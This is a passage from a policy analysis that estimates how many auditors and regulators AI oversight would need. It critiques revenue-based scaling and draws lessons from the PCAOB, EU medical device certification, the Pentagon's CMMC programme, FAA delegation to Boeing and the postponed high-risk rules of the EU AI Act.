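Stein and colleagues, summarising research on auditing, expect auditors chosen by the company they audit to be lenient in the hope of being rehired, whereas auditors appointed by a public body have to show good work to be reappointed. They warn that public appointment alone isn't enough, because many publicly appointed auditors also sell consulting, which creates conflicts of interest.

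The temptation could be much stronger in AI. Deloitte has 926 SEC-registered clients, so an average client is about a tenth of a percent of the total. If three firms shared six frontier developers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from frontier audits. A large accounting firm with other business could absorb the loss, but a small specialist might not survive it.

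Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and would standardise the terms of engagement so that developers can't shop around for a friendly auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and "urgent" work on other ways to pay auditors. The overseer could, for example, choose the auditor and pay them from a levy on developers. The PCAOB's support fee shows that such a levy can work, although it covers only the PCAOB's own costs and listed companies still hire their auditors directly.

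Third-party appointment would take few extra people. With six developers, a handful of officials could select the auditors and manage the contracts. Cooling-off periods require more staff. California's twelve-month rule bars an auditor recently hired from a developer only from auditing her old employer, so she could still work on the other five. A rule covering all frontier audits would take her out of the audit workforce for the full year.

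Concentration also makes the overseer's job harder. The Big Four's audit clients make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. If the PCAOB banned one of the four, hundreds of large companies would need a new auditor, and the three remaining firms might already sell them services that an independent auditor isn't allowed to provide. An AI overseer with three firms to inspect would have the same trouble using its strongest penalty, a ban. Splitting the work among more firms would help, but each would have even fewer clients, and several would have to build the same expertise.

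### What the inspections find

The PCAOB's most serious common finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. The rates below come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), which covers inspections of 143 firms and of parts of 780 public company audits.

| Firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
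|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

More than two decades after Congress created the PCAOB, its inspectors still find that nearly a quarter of the audits they examine lack sufficient evidence. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the broker-dealer audits inspected in 2025. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so these rates don't describe all audits. Still, they show that auditors sign some opinions after doing too little work, even though an inspector may ask to see the file.

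The audit industry replies that a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out that only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led the company to correct its published accounts. Those audits were probably all by the six largest firms, whose 13% deficiency rate implies that about 40 of them were deficient. The reply is fair in that a company's accounts can be accurate even if its auditor is careless. But companies correct only the errors that someone finds, so the number of corrections probably understates what poor audits miss.

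The improvement is also in some doubt. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), and then fell to 8% within two years. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and puts the odds that chance explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. The four firms' reports also carry dates up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to delete findings, but says this is speculation about a confidential process. A change in how inspectors choose audits could also have lowered the rate. Outsiders can't easily tell better auditing from softer inspection, and a developer's critics would face the same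 problem with an AI overseer whose discussions were secret.

### Accounting rules and AI rules

Financial auditors work with detailed standards that define, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue and what evidence the auditor needs. A firm can therefore give much of the testing to junior staff, and an inspector who finds a gap can point to the rule the firm broke. AI has no settled standard for how many attempts to break a safeguard are enough, or for how low a model must score before an auditor can call it safe. As a result, more of the work goes to senior people, who are the hardest to find, and each dispute takes longer to resolve.

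This objection is strongest for model tests. Checking whether a developer followed its own procedures is much the same work as checking whether a bank did. Brundage and colleagues want a standards body that can revise its rules as quickly as the private sector changes, and they would let auditors set their own measures instead of accepting those a company has chosen. That flexibility is sensible while the science is young, but it makes inspection harder, because two auditors could use different tests and both could reasonably defend their choice.

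### The hours of a large audit applied to Illinois

American companies must disclose what they pay their auditors but not the hours worked, so the hours for a very large audit have to be estimated from the fee. The largest companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year. At an assumed fee of $30 million and an assumed average price of $300 an hour across senior and junior staff, one audit takes 100,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that an auditor works 1,800 hours a year, or 180 in each of ten working months, and that six developers fall under SB 315, each with one audit a year.

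| Hours per audit | Person-months per audit | Auditors per developer | Auditors for six developers | Fee per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, as in the very large financial audit | 556 | 56 | 333 | $30 million |
| 30,000 | 167 | 17 | 100 | $9 million |
| 10,000 | 56 | 6 | 33 | $3 million |

The top row is almost certainly too high for Illinois. A very large financial audit covers subsidiaries in dozens of countries and every account big enough to matter to investors. The Illinois audit is much narrower and doesn't require a model test. A tenth of the hours seems a more sensible starting point. That would take 33 auditors, which is still about twice the upper estimate of 17 based on the prices of the first two AI Assurance Levels. The number could rise towards the middle row if a court or a later law expected the auditor to verify every significant safety claim as thoroughly as a financial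 auditor checks a balance sheet.

The penalty in the Illinois act is also weak compared with these fees. The smallest audit in the table costs $3 million, three times the maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit. The fine alone would not persuade a developer to comply, though it would have other reasons to, such as its reputation and its customers' demands.

Illinois would need more people if it also had an overseer of auditors. At the PCAOB's five to ten person-months per audit reviewed, checking all six Illinois audits every year would take three to six people. The overseer would also have to write standards, investigate complaints and run itself, which might bring its staff to about 12. With 33 auditors, overseers would then make up more than a quarter of the workforce, compared with at most an eighth in accounting. If the audits took only as much work as those at the least demanding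 AI Assurance Level, the whole market would have five to ten auditors, fewer than the overseer's staff.

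## Scaling other regulators to the size of the AI industry

The estimates of 120 supervisors and 33 auditors both start from a count of six companies, whereas Stein and colleagues scaled by revenue. For each of several American industries, they divided the number of officials who do audit work by the industry's annual revenue. They then multiplied each ratio by $25 billion, their figure for generative AI revenue in the United States in 2024. They concluded that a country the size of the United States would need "100s" of full-time auditing staff. This has become the best-known scaled estimate for AI.

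### Aircraft, medical devices and the "100s"

For aviation, Stein and colleagues counted 1,822 staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and $63 billion in revenue:

1,822 ÷ 63 ≈ 28.9 staff per $1 billion

28.9 × 25 ≈ 720 people

They published this as a range of 600 to 900. For medical devices, they counted 1,207 FDA staff and $185 billion in revenue:

1,207 ÷ 185 ≈ 6.5 staff per $1 billion

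6.5 × 25 ≈ 160 people

The published range is 100 to 200 people. Estimates scaled from the other industries range from under 30 people (accounting and radio devices) to between 1,250 and 2,000 (nuclear plant cybersecurity).

Rather than average these results, Stein and colleagues ranked the industries by criticality and by how few companies dominate the market. They argued that an AI regulator should have roughly as many staff as regulators of industries with a similar rank. The row for AI in their summary table contains only question marks, so "100s" is a judgement they made after looking at the other rows. The figures for aviation and medical devices fit that estimate. The paper's abstract names nuclear safety as one of its two comparisons, but the nuclear cybersecurity regulator doesn't fit, with about 40 relevant staff before scaling and well over 1,000 after it.

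About 620 of the 720 people in the aviation result would need technical skills if the AI regulator had the same share of technical staff as the FAA, which Stein and colleagues put at about 86%. The 720 does not include lawyers. Stein and colleagues reproduce a table by Van Loo (2019) in which staff who monitor companies make up 93% of the combined number of monitors and lawyers at the FAA, but only 53% at the SEC. An AI regulator with 720 monitors would have about 54 lawyers if it worked like the FAA, and about 640 if it went to court as often as the SEC.

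Stein and colleagues present these figures as rough approximations and concede in a footnote that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily correlate with the demand for audits. That caveat has mattered a great deal because AI revenue has grown so fast since 2024.

### The same ratio with 2026 revenue

In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Six weeks earlier Reuters had reported, from a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Neither company has confirmed its figure. Together they come to about $135 billion, and the aviation ratio gives

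28.9 × 135 ≈ 3,900 people

The medical device ratio gives about 880 people. Both figures are 5.4 times the 2024 results, yet the number of companies has hardly changed. Stein and colleagues assumed six firms when they estimated how concentrated the AI market was, and about six developers may fall under the Illinois act.

At the aviation ratio, about 2,000 officials would oversee OpenAI alone. The company had fewer than 3,000 employees when Stein and colleagues wrote their paper. OpenAI has grown since, but it is hard to imagine what 2,000 officials would examine there.

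The comparison between the two years isn't exact. The 2026 figures are run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a full year. They include worldwide sales but only for OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out Google and all other companies. If half the revenue came from the United States, the aviation result would be about 1,950. The $25 billion was a forecast for a whole market, including firms that sell products built on other companies' models. It came from a Statista page on North America, so it may include Canada and Mexico. Even so, the estimate would have stayed at its 2024 level only if less than a fifth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue came from the United States.

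Scaling a regulator by revenue works better for aviation than for AI. An airline that doubles its revenue has usually bought more aircraft and hired more pilots and mechanics, and the FAA has to inspect or certify them. An AI developer can double its revenue by selling the same model to twice as many customers, and one evaluation of the model covers them all. If developers halved their prices and sold the same amount, the calculation would halve the number of auditors even though the models were just as dangerous. The Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested are free to download, so a regulator sized by revenue might have almost nobody to test them.

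Revenue still helps in estimating how much oversight the AI industry needs. A weak safeguard does more damage in a model that hundreds of millions of people use than in one that hardly anyone uses. More customers also connect the model to more systems, which leads to more incidents to investigate. Oversight work probably grows with revenue, but much less than proportionally.

### Errors and mismatches in the inputs

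The result for nuclear cybersecurity doesn't match its inputs. The appendix lists 36 staff and $0.36 billion in revenue, which is 100 staff per $1 billion, but it gives the ratio as 66.67. That would be correct for 24 staff, so the calculation may use an earlier staff count. The correct ratio gives 2,500 people for a $25 billion industry, which is above the top of the published range. Readers who have only the conference proceedings version can't find the mistake because it omits the appendices.

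A more serious problem is that the $0.36 billion is the estimated market for protecting nuclear plants from hackers, not the plants' revenue. Stein and colleagues multiplied staff per billion dollars of security spending by the AI industry's total revenue. The matching figure would be AI developers' spending on security. If that were 2% of $25 billion, or $0.5 billion, the estimate would fall from 2,500 people to 50. The row for power grid cybersecurity has the same problem, and its result would fall from 340 people to seven.

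The sizes of the security markets are estimates that rest on several assumptions. For power grids, Stein and colleagues began with a worldwide market of $8.6 billion for cybersecurity in the energy sector. They assigned 90% of it to industrial users, divided that equally among the categories of industrial user, and multiplied the result by the American share of all cybersecurity revenue, which gave $0.81 billion.

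They also divided staff equally among tasks when a regulator's documents didn't give a figure for each one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had 254 people working towards a broad objective with three goals. One goal had four tasks, and Stein and colleagues assumed that half of one task was relevant:

254 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/2 ≈ 10.6 people

They rounded this up to 11. If the task took half of the people working on its goal, instead of a quarter, the estimate for AI would double. Equal division is a reasonable default when nothing better is available, and the appendix states the rule openly. But a ratio such as 13.58 staff per $1 billion looks precise while resting on very little evidence about how staff spend their time.

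The aviation figures for staff and revenue cover different activities. The revenue covers only commercial aircraft, but 1,370 of the 1,822 staff work in Flight Standards, the part of the FAA that oversees airlines, pilots and mechanics. The other 452 presumably do most of the certifying of aircraft designs, which is closer to testing an AI model. Dividing only those 452 by the $63 billion gives 7.2 staff per $1 billion of revenue, or about 180 people for AI in 2024 instead of 720.

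The accounting row, by contrast, undercounts staff. It includes two officials at the SEC but leaves out the PCAOB's 864 employees, perhaps because the PCAOB isn't technically a government body. Assuming American accounting firms earn about $140 billion a year, including the PCAOB gives 6.2 staff per $1 billion and about 155 people for AI. That is almost the same as for medical devices, where officials examine the products themselves. Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies need fewer staff when they only oversee private auditors, but the accounting row supports this much less once the PCAOB is included.

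There are also two smaller errors. The radio device ratio of 0.24 staff per $1 billion uses worldwide revenue. Using only the American share would raise it to about 0.82, but either ratio gives fewer than 30 people. The medical device ratio of 6.5 combines staff figures from a 2018 document with a 2024 revenue forecast, so the true ratio is somewhat higher if the FDA hired more people as the market grew.

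Stein and colleagues left online platforms out of their summary table because the regulator is European. The European Commission was hiring 50 people to enforce its rules on the largest platforms. Platform regulation is arguably the closest comparison to AI, since a few large software companies dominate the market. Stein and colleagues divided the 50 by $14 billion, their figure for the EU platform economy's 2020 revenue, and got 3.6 staff per $1 billion. This ratio can't be used to estimate AI staffing, because the $14 billion isn't the revenue of the companies that the 50 people would oversee.

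| Comparison | Published range for 2024 | With better-matched inputs, 2024 | The same at $135 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, certification staff only | 600–900 | 180 | 970 |
| Medical devices | 100–200 | 160 | 880 |
| Accounting, including the PCAOB | Under 30 | 155 | 840 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity, scaled to security spending | 1,250–2,000 | 50 | 270 |
| Power grid cybersecurity, scaled to security spending | 250–400 | 7 | 37 |

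With these changes, the first three comparisons give between 155 and 180 people for 2024, compared with published results of under 30 to 900 for the same industries. The new estimate is well below the published range for aviation, above it for accounting, and within it for medical devices. The three estimates agree partly by luck, since the accounting result depends on an assumed revenue and the aviation result on a guess about who does what. Better inputs also don't fix the method, because the estimates in the last column still rise more than fivefold in two years for about the same number of developers.

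### Revenue, companies, products or people

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require developers to get approval for frontier AI, concludes that a frontier AI regulator "would hardly require a comparable budget" to the FDA's because it would oversee far fewer products and facilities. In 2024, the FDA had $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, and its responsibilities included about 30,000 products and 40,000 production and development facilities.

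The conclusion is surely right, but the averages behind it are a poor guide to staffing. The FDA spends about $153,000 per product. At that rate, overseeing the 24 models a year in the earlier invented example would cost $3.7 million. That would pay for about eight people at IFP's full cost of $454,000 each, or about a third of one person's year per model. Most medical products on the market passed their main review long ago and need only occasional attention. A new frontier model is much more like a new drug, which occupies a whole team for months.

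The table applies one ratio of each kind to frontier AI. It assumes six developers that together release 24 models a year and employ 20,000 people on frontier models. For nuclear power, it also assumes that an average plant has 1,000 workers.

| What the estimate scales with | Ratio | People for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | FAA: 28.9 staff per $1 billion | 720 |
| Revenue, autumn 2026 | The same | 3,900 |
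| Companies | New York Fed in 2014: 20 staff per firm | 120 |
| Products, average for all on the market | FDA: $153,000 per product | 8 |
| Products, new examinations only | UK AISI: 33–67 person-months per model | 80–160 |
| People employed in the regulated activity | Nuclear resident inspectors: 2 per 1,000 workers | 40 |

The largest result is nearly 500 times the smallest. Much of that difference disappears if the calculations count what the law requires officials to examine.

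For a rule that requires testing before release, as OpenAI's blueprint does, the estimate should multiply the number of new models by the labour each new examination takes. That number depends on how the law defines a new model, and a developer could reduce it by calling a release an update. A good definition would therefore be based on how much the model's capabilities or safeguards had changed.

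The number of companies is a better basis for scaling annual audits and continuous supervision. The Illinois auditor examines one framework, one set of internal controls and one group of managers, whether the developer earns $1 billion a year or $70 billion. Companies still differ in complexity, as the different sizes of the New York Fed's teams show. A regulator could start with a small team of the same size for each developer and add people for those with more models in internal use or a more complicated organisation.

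Counting workers makes sense when a rule applies to individuals. The FAA certifies pilots and mechanics one by one, so more of them mean more work. California's registry of AI auditors will also have more work as more auditors register. But the number of employees is a poor measure of how hard a developer is to supervise. Google had close to 200,000 employees when Stein and colleagues wrote, so two inspectors per 1,000 employees would put about 400 officials at Google alone, mostly to watch people who never work on a frontier model. If a developer handed much of its research to AI systems and employed fewer people, the ratio would also assign it fewer inspectors just as its work became harder to follow.

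None of these measures suits the staff who build tests. The 70 test developers in IFP's equipped centre could build the same test of hacking ability for one model or for 20. The number of such staff needed is closer to fixed, which may be why the smallest industry in Stein and colleagues' comparison has the highest ratio of staff to revenue. Even a tiny industry needs a few people who understand it, and scaling from $0.36 billion to $25 billion in revenue multiplies that minimum by 69, which gives too high an estimate. A sounder estimate would set the number of core staff separately and scale only the number of examiners.

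Revenue is still useful for estimating the staff needed to enforce laws that cover thousands of ordinary products. Under the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, a larger market will probably mean more companies and systems to check, so staff could reasonably grow with sales. Revenue also makes sense as a basis for charging developers for their own oversight. Employing 120 supervisors would cost $52 million a year, or 0.04% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenue. At the same cost per person, 3,900 people would cost about 1.3% of that revenue, so the industry could afford far more staff than overseeing six developers would require.

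## Laws that required assessments before there were enough assessors

AI developers could easily afford the oversight that a law might require, but there also have to be enough assessors when the law takes effect. When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2021, about 20 firms had approval to certify the devices. The US Defense Department planned outside security checks of tens of thousands of contractors when there were fewer than 800 certified assessors. American aviation officials have long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification. The EU has postponed part of its AI Act, partly because the bodies that would check compliance weren't ready.

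### Medical devices in the European Union

A company needs a certificate from a "notified body" before it can sell a pacemaker in the EU. A notified body is a firm, usually private, that a national authority has approved to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the firm. More than 50 firms did this work under the old medical device directives. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017 after a scandal over breast implants filled with industrial silicone, required stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers and made every notified body apply for approval again.

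The MDR took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, counts 18 approved firms in 2020 and 25 in 2021. That was less than half the number approved under the old rules, and each assessment now took longer. Devices with old certificates could stay on sale for a few more years before needing new certificates.

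The table's figures for applications and certificates come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys notified bodies for the European Commission. The last count of notified bodies comes from Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026).

| Date | Notified bodies that year | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Applications per certificate |
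|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 | 7.8 |
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 4.1 |
| October 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 3.2 |
| October 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 2.7 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 1.9 |

McCarty (November 2022) reported in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* that more than 17,000 old certificates would expire by the end of 2024. Notified bodies had issued 921 new ones in the six months to October 2022. At that rate, replacing 17,000 would have taken about nine years.

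The EU responded in March 2023 by extending the deadlines. Old certificates had been due to expire by May 2024 at the latest. They could now last until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, manufacturers had to apply for a new certificate by May 2024 and sign a contract with a notified body by September 2024. This condition was meant to stop companies from waiting until the last moment, but it caused another rush. Notified bodies received 5,563 applications between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two of the surveys.

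The backlog was certainly large, but the gap between applications and certificates, nearly 14,900 in February 2026, doesn't show how many devices are waiting. The applications include ones that notified bodies refused, ones that manufacturers withdrew and requests to change an existing certificate, and a single application can lead to several certificates. Only about 9,700 of the 18,200 certificates in the study's more frequent survey were first-time certificates. The gap is still often mistaken for the queue. For example, *EU MDR notified body capacity crisis* (Chen, 2026) treats a similar gap as more than 15,000 applications "still in the pipeline".

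More assessors would also have removed only part of the delay. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months from contract to certificate when they assessed both a product and the company's quality system, and 29% took 19 to 24 months. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58% of that time, for example to answer questions or find missing evidence, so the notified body would have it for just over six months of a 15-month assessment. Incomplete applications caused 39% of refusals. Another 26% were for kinds of device that the notified body wasn't approved to assess, so even a notified body with free staff could turn a manufacturer away.

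After the deadlines had moved, some of the new capacity went unused. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that notified bodies cut staff because they had less work. Applications to Team-NB's members fell from about 6,400 in 2024 to 5,000 in 2025, even though the association had gained two members. Manufacturers may still rush to finish before the new deadlines, and the notified bodies might then have to rehire.

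### Security checks on American defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a Defense Department programme to check whether contractors protect sensitive government information. Contractors already had to meet the security standard, but they mostly assessed themselves. Under CMMC, many would need a certificate from a private assessment firm authorised by a nonprofit, the Cyber AB.

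The department introduced the programme in 2020 with five levels. A review in 2021 reduced them to three and let more contractors assess themselves, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Rulemaking then took until late 2025. Phase 1, which requires self-assessments, began that November. Under Phase 2, new contracts would have started requiring outside assessments on 10 November 2026.

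Poireault (2026), in *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, estimates that roughly 80,000 companies would need a CMMC assessment. ISI's *CMMC timeline planning in 2026*, citing a Cyber AB presentation from February, gives about 118,000, along with around 100 authorised firms and fewer than 800 certified assessors. ISI sells compliance services and benefits from a sense of urgency, but its count of authorised firms agrees with others. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported 92 in December 2025 and 103 later.

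A certificate lasts three years, so 80,000 companies would need about 27,000 assessments a year and 118,000 would need about 39,000. Suppose each assessment occupies two assessors for three weeks, and each assessor can do 14 a year. Then 800 assessors could complete

800 ÷ 2 × 14 = 5,600 assessments a year

Meeting the demand would take 3,800 to 5,600 assessors, roughly five to seven times as many as there were. This assumes each assessment takes three weeks. If one week were enough, the 800 existing assessors could complete 16,800 assessments a year, still well short of the lower estimate of demand. The department planned to phase in the requirement as it awarded contracts, so the full demand would not have arrived in the first year.

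Contractors were already waiting for assessments before Phase 2 began. CyberSheath, another compliance company, reported that assessment firms were taking bookings six to nine months ahead when they had awarded only 431 certificates. The head of a consultancy estimated in the later ExecutiveGov report that about 1% of the contractors that needed a certificate had one.

In March 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, warned officials that, among other gaps, the department had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. It recommended that the department document the outside factors that could seriously affect the programme and plan for them, and the department agreed. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) had already made ten recommendations and warned that, without an effective authorisation process, the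 department couldn't be sure that every assessment firm was qualified. Authorising firms faster might have shortened the queue but made this problem worse.

The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start, but kept the self-assessments, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). (The Trump administration has renamed the Defense Department the Department of War.) It gave cost as the main reason. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that suppliers had also complained of long waits for audits and said they were reconsidering defence work. The shortage of assessors therefore added to the pressure for a suspension but was not the only cause.

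The costs were high even without an outside assessor. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* quotes government estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the cost. Doubling the number of assessors might have shortened the waits and lowered the fees, but most of the cost would have remained.

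The suspension has outlasted the 60-day review that came with it. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers were to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and from those still open for bids. In late October the department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was still on hold on 18 November, when the head of a five-person company testified at a congressional hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The company had received a quote of almost $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment. The witness said the task force favoured marking sensitive information more clearly. Fewer companies would then hold such information, so fewer would need an assessor.

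Many contractors are continuing anyway. In a survey reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026), 78% said they were still working towards certification or already had it, and only 23% of the large contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin, which ran the survey, employs CMMC assessors, and the companies that responded probably care more about certification than most. Still, the result suggests large customers can sustain demand for assessments after the government withdraws its requirement.

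For everyone else, the department relies on self-assessment and the threat of prosecution. In November 2026, two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had failed to meet security requirements and submitted inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The alleged false claims ran from January 2018 to October 2024. A settlement that large may make other companies more careful, but it came almost nine years after the problems allegedly began.

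### Aircraft certification by the manufacturer's employees

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and American law lets it delegate the work. At Boeing, selected employees test components, review designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the unit that did this had about 1,500 Boeing employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, or about one official for every 33 employees.

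Delegation is defensible because most certification work concerns well-understood parts and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. American airlines also had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes. The FAA would have needed hundreds more engineers to repeat all the work, and they might have found few problems that Boeing had missed.

The weakness showed when Boeing added new software to the 737 MAX. The software, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An international panel of regulators found in October 2019 that the FAA had not adequately understood how the software worked. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

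The House transportation committee's September 2020 report described conflicts of interest in the arrangement. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, but they did not report this to the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

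A larger FAA office might have asked better questions, but it could still have missed the danger, because Boeing did not clearly explain how powerful the software had become. The staff shortage and the withheld information made each other worse. With 45 people to oversee 1,500 delegates, the FAA had to trust Boeing to identify the parts that deserved attention.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve individual delegates and assign safety advisers to them, and the law penalises managers who interfere with the delegates' work. The agency also took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and of each 787 in 2022. In 2022 it counted more than 100 people overseeing Boeing, up from about 80, although this count appears to be broader than the earlier count of 45.

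In January 2024, after these changes, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The following month, an expert panel found that delegates could still face interference and retaliation. The FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume some of the final inspections in September 2025, alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

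### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, either because the Act lists their use, such as ranking job applicants, or because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The rules for listed uses were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The EU has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

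When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that technical standards, guidance and other compliance tools were late, and that member states had been slow to designate national authorities and the notified bodies that assess products. Standards mattered more than notified bodies. The Commission originally wanted the rules to start a set period after it had confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the new dates. It did not propose waiting for a minimum number of notified bodies. The Parliament and the member states replaced the conditional start with fixed dates.

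A shortage of notified bodies could hardly have been the main obstacle for most of the listed uses, because the Act lets their developers assess themselves. The important exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, whose developers can assess themselves only if they apply the official standards in full. Without standards, they have to go to a notified body, so late standards increase the demand for assessors and make each assessment harder.

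As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the firm that already assesses a medical device to check its AI too, if the firm can show that it has the expertise. Notified bodies that were still working through MDR applications would have had to take on this extra work and recruit AI specialists for it. It is unclear how many bodies member states have designated for the AI Act since the Commission's proposal. The official reasons show that the Commission was worried about a shortage, but they give no estimate of its size.

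### A deadline that tightened as staff arrived

The FDA, by contrast, raised its targets as it hired staff. Around 1990 it often took two years or more to decide on a new drug. Company fees introduced by a 1992 law then paid for about 600 extra staff over five years. The FDA promised to decide on 55% of new drug applications from fiscal 1994 on time, which usually meant within a year. The target rose to 70%, 80% and then 90% for applications from the next three fiscal years. The FDA met these targets, and typical approval times fell to about a year.

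The FDA had advantages over a new AI regulator. It already employed experienced reviewers who could train others, and it could recruit from large professions such as medicine and statistics. The money also arrived before the strictest deadline. The MDR, in contrast, made existing notified bodies reapply for approval while their workload was growing.

A regulator can meet its deadlines without reviewing well. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues argued in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, which would suggest that reviewers had hurried. The FDA disputed their data, and a corrected analysis found a weaker effect. An AI regulator that copied the FDA's targets would still have the same incentive to be less thorough in order to finish on time.

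### Which of these could happen with six developers

Six frontier developers are too few to create a queue of 17,000 certificates. If each Illinois audit took a tenth of the hours of a very large financial audit, the audits would need about 33 people in total, fewer than one-twentieth of the number of CMMC assessors. But a small market is more vulnerable to the loss of a firm. If one of three audit firms withdrew, a third of the developers might have no auditor that year, and the remaining firms might not have the staff to take them on.

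A law can be delayed however many companies it covers. Delay was hard to avoid under the MDR because medical devices without new certificates would have had to leave the market, and patients would have suffered. The Illinois act creates less pressure to delay because a developer that can't find an auditor risks a fine but can keep selling its models. A law that made an audit a condition of release would be stronger, but it would give companies a better argument for postponement if auditors were scarce.

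Postponing a requirement could reduce the supply of auditors more in AI than it did in other fields. Defence contractors continued to buy assessments partly because their customers wanted them. A firm that had hired ten people to audit frontier developers would have few other clients for their work, and might lose them before the requirement took effect.

Delegating checks to the regulated company is the response that best suits an industry with few developers. It doesn't require thousands of firms, as Boeing shows, and it is most tempting where the company employs most of the experts. Suppose six developers each had 100 employees testing models for dangerous capabilities. At the FAA's old ratio for Boeing, 18 officials could oversee all 600. This would be far cheaper than employing independent evaluators, but the officials would depend on the developers to report unexpected results, and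 the arrangement failed at Boeing on this point.

The EU already delegates some evaluation by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run their own. The AI Office can repeat a test, which is an important safeguard if it has the staff to do so. It would probably learn more by repeating tests of new capabilities than by choosing tests at random, because the 737 MAX inquiries found the most serious failures in a new part of the design.

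Checks can also become less thorough without any change in the law. The Defense Department openly replaced outside assessments with self-assessments for most contractors. With six AI developers, the change would be harder to see, since an auditor might interview five employees instead of 20, or accept the company's test results without repeating a sample. Based on the costs that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated for their levels of assurance, covering six developers would take five to ten people at the first level and 17 or more at the second. If the law doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be, as in Illinois, a shortage of auditors could push all the audits towards the first level while every developer remained formally compliant.

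Phasing in a requirement by company size works when there are many companies. American rules on audits of internal financial controls applied first to larger listed companies, from late 2004. Regulators repeatedly postponed the rules for the smallest companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted those companies permanently. This let accounting firms build up experience, while the audits covered most of the stock market's value from early on. Phasing in by size would achieve little in Illinois, where the revenue threshold already excludes small developers. Raising the threshold could exempt one or two companies, but their models might be as dangerous as those of their larger rivals.

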